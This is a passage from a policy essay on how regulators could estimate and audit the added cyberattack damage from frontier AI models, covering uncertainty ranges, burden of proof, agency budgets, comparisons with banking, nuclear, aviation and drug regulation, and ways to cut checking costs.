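Murray and colleagues acknowledge in their paper on the method that little data on harm from AI exists to test such estimates. But they argue that numbers can at least be checked later. A prediction that losses will rise tenfold is much easier to disprove than a prediction of "significant" harm. If losses barely change, the regulator knows that something in its estimate was wrong.

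### When the limit falls inside the range

In an invented example, a regulator forbids the release of any AI model that adds more than $150 million a year in damage from one kind of cyberattack. The regulator believes that 200 criminal groups each make 5 attempts a year, that each success costs $10 million, and that the model raises the chance of success by 1 percentage point. Of the 1,000 attempts a year, 10 more would succeed, adding $100 million in damage, so the model would pass.

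But suppose the testers can say only that the rise is between 0.5 and 3 points. The added damage could then be anything from $50 million to $300 million, and the limit lies inside that range. If 1 point is the most likely value and the likelihood falls in a straight line towards each end, the regulator could compare any of these figures with the limit:

| Figure the regulator uses | Added damage per year | Result |
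|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the range | $50 million | Passes |
| Most likely value | $100 million | Passes |
| Median | $142 million | Passes |
| Average | $150 million | Exactly at the limit |
| 95th percentile | $250 million | Fails |
| Top of the range | $300 million | Fails |

The average is higher than the most likely value because the range extends further upwards than downwards. A law that mentions only "estimated damage" would leave the developer and the regulator to argue about which figure to use, even if they agreed on every input.

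The result also depends on who has to prove the case. With a 45 percent chance that the damage exceeds the limit, the model fails if the developer must show with 95 percent confidence that it is within the limit. The developer can release it if the regulator must instead show, with the same confidence, that it is over the limit.

The burden of proof also affects what the developer does. A developer that has to prove its model is safe enough gains from better tests, because they might narrow the range of risk estimates. If the regulator has to prove that the model is not safe enough, the developer gains from keeping that range wide and has little reason to give testers more time or access.

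An agency could use intelligence about the number of groups to determine whether the risk exceeds the limit, even without better tests. If it finds that only 100 groups exist, the range falls to between $25 million and $150 million, and even the top doesn't exceed the limit. If it finds more than 600, even the bottom of the range is over the limit. For any number in between, the result still depends on how the law treats uncertainty.

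### Staff, money and time

The regulator would have to do most of this work before a developer finished its AI model. METR took two months to review one section of an Anthropic report, and by then Anthropic had built a much more capable model. A regulator that began recruiting experts only when a developer submitted a model would also fall behind. It would need its figures for gangs, attempts and losses in advance, so that it could spend the weeks before release on testing. The developer would have to provide the model early enough for those tests, with its safeguards both on and off, so that the regulator could measure what the model can do and how often the safeguards stop it.

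Computing power for such tests is affordable. A typical successful run of AISI's hardest network test cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, so 350 runs at that price would cost about $150,000.

Experts' time wouldn't cost much. If each estimate takes 20 minutes, two rounds of 50 estimates take an expert about 33 hours. Nine experts for each of nine attacks would need about 2,700 hours in total, or $540,000 at $200 an hour. Recruiting them would be harder, because if about one in five accepts, as in SaferAI's study, a regulator would have to approach nearly 400 people to fill 81 places. Anyone who worked with secret intelligence about attackers would also need a security clearance.

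Britain's AISI has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to computing power. An estimate like SaferAI's would use only a small part of that budget, which also has to cover all of AISI's research and other testing.

CAISI, in the United States, is much smaller. Congress's 2026 spending agreement set aside up to $10 million for it, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. IFP, a think tank that wants CAISI to have more money, puts the center's operating budget at $15 million. Michael Kratsios, the White House's top science official, told a House hearing in January that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

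Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman at the hearing, said CAISI probably needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In June, he and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward a draft bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which has a section on CAISI.

The EU's AI Office can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, so it doesn't need to employ every specialist. It would still need people who could judge the experts' work.

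All these budgets are small compared with what developers could lose. If Wiblin is right, Anthropic was forgoing billions in revenue by not releasing Mythos. A company with $1 billion at stake could spend more than AISI's yearly budget disputing a regulator's estimate and still profit.

### AI compared with other industries

The table sets frontier AI beside the older industries. The Gujarat row describes the experimental rules.

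| Industry | Who estimates | What the regulator gets | Scale or cost of the check | Who pays | If the figures differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European bank loans | The bank | Estimates and later defaults | About 100 staff for the 2017–2021 review | Banks, through fees | The supervisor can require changes |
| US stress tests | The Fed and the bank | Details of loans and trading positions | 21 models for 32 banks | The Fed | The Fed's figure sets the capital buffer |
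| US reactors | The owner and the NRC | Faults and plant changes, some reported voluntarily | About $55,000 per reactor a year | Mostly owners, through fees | The NRC hears the owner, then decides |
| Gujarat's factories | Private auditors | Pollution readings, with a fifth repeated | $900 per audit, plus back-checks | A central fund | Less accurate auditors earn less |
| US airliners | The manufacturer before approval, the FAA in service | Design analyses and some operating data | One remaining expert in the FAA's method | The public, though manufacturers pay their own checkers | The head of the FAA decides on grounding |
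| US drugs | The company, then the FDA | Results for each patient | $4.7 million application fee | Companies and taxpayers | The FDA decides and can order a re-examination |
| Frontier AI | The developer, while governments test abilities | What developers share or the EU demands | £66 million a year for all AISI's work | Mostly taxpayers | No set procedure |

AI should take less work to check in one respect, because only a handful of companies build frontier models, while Gujarat's pollution board regulates about 20,000 plants. An AI regulator could also reuse much of one risk estimate for every developer. For example, the number of ransomware gangs without AI and the cost of an attack without it don't depend on which company's model is being assessed. The NRC, by contrast, needs a separate risk model for nearly every reactor.

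Reactors change slowly, yet the NRC struggled to update its risk models even once every six years. AI models change faster, and AISI tested GPT-6 Astra's successor within three months of Astra's release. An AI regulator that fell a year behind would be estimating the risk from models that many attackers had already replaced.

Severe accidents are rare in both nuclear power and AI, but nuclear engineers can learn how often a generator fails from thousands of routine starts. An AI regulator would also need to account for criminals who look for ways around safeguards. If one developer blocks requests for help with ransomware, a gang may switch to another developer's model or take up fraud instead. The harm that one AI model adds therefore depends on which other models are available, and the regulator would have to keep revising its baseline as competitors released new ones.

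### Ways to spend less

A regulator could save a lot of work by making full estimates only for AI models near the limit. In the $150 million example, a quick test might suggest that a model raises the chance of success by 0.1 to 0.6 points. The added damage would be at most $60 million, so the model could pass without further work. A model that raised the chance by 4 to 10 points would add at least $400 million and could fail just as quickly.

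The regulator would have to run the quick test itself. If it relied on the company's figure to decide which models were near the limit, a company could avoid a full estimate by reporting a lower risk. German banks understated risk most for the loans that looked safest, so the regulator should also make full estimates for a few apparently safe models picked at random.

Random checks are less effective when there are few models. If a regulator gives each new model a one-in-five chance of a full estimate, and a developer releases four models a year, there is a 41 percent chance that none of them gets one. The regulator could instead check part of every estimate. For an attack with nine steps, it could have its own experts re-estimate two steps, and keep its choice secret until the company had submitted its figures. This could expose a badly distorted step, but the regulator would have only a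 22 percent chance of picking it.

It would rarely expose small distortions in every step, like those in the earlier example of a biological attack. Lowering the probability of each of the nine steps by a tenth reduces the estimated overall chance of success by 61 percent.

Governments could also share the work. AISI and CAISI have already tested models together, and a joint panel would make better use of the few suitable experts. An intelligence agency might agree to share its estimate of how many gangs exist without revealing its sources. But the panel's mistakes would then end up in every government's estimate, much as errors in the reactor owners' assumptions could end up in the NRC's models.

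Sharing also depends on whether governments are willing to release their results. Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter in June about reports that CAISI had received orders to stop publishing its test findings. Under such a ban, CAISI might still be able to share its findings privately with allies, but outside researchers couldn't check the findings for errors.

Finally, developers could pay. If six companies split the $100 million a year that Obernolte suggested for CAISI, each would pay about $17 million. A fee system like the FDA's would limit the influence that any one company could buy.

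Voluntary contributions offer less protection. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems safe and under control. That is about 8 percent of AISI's yearly budget. The money is for research, not for testing OpenAI's models, but a regulator that came to depend on such gifts would have to worry that it might not get another if it produced a critical estimate.
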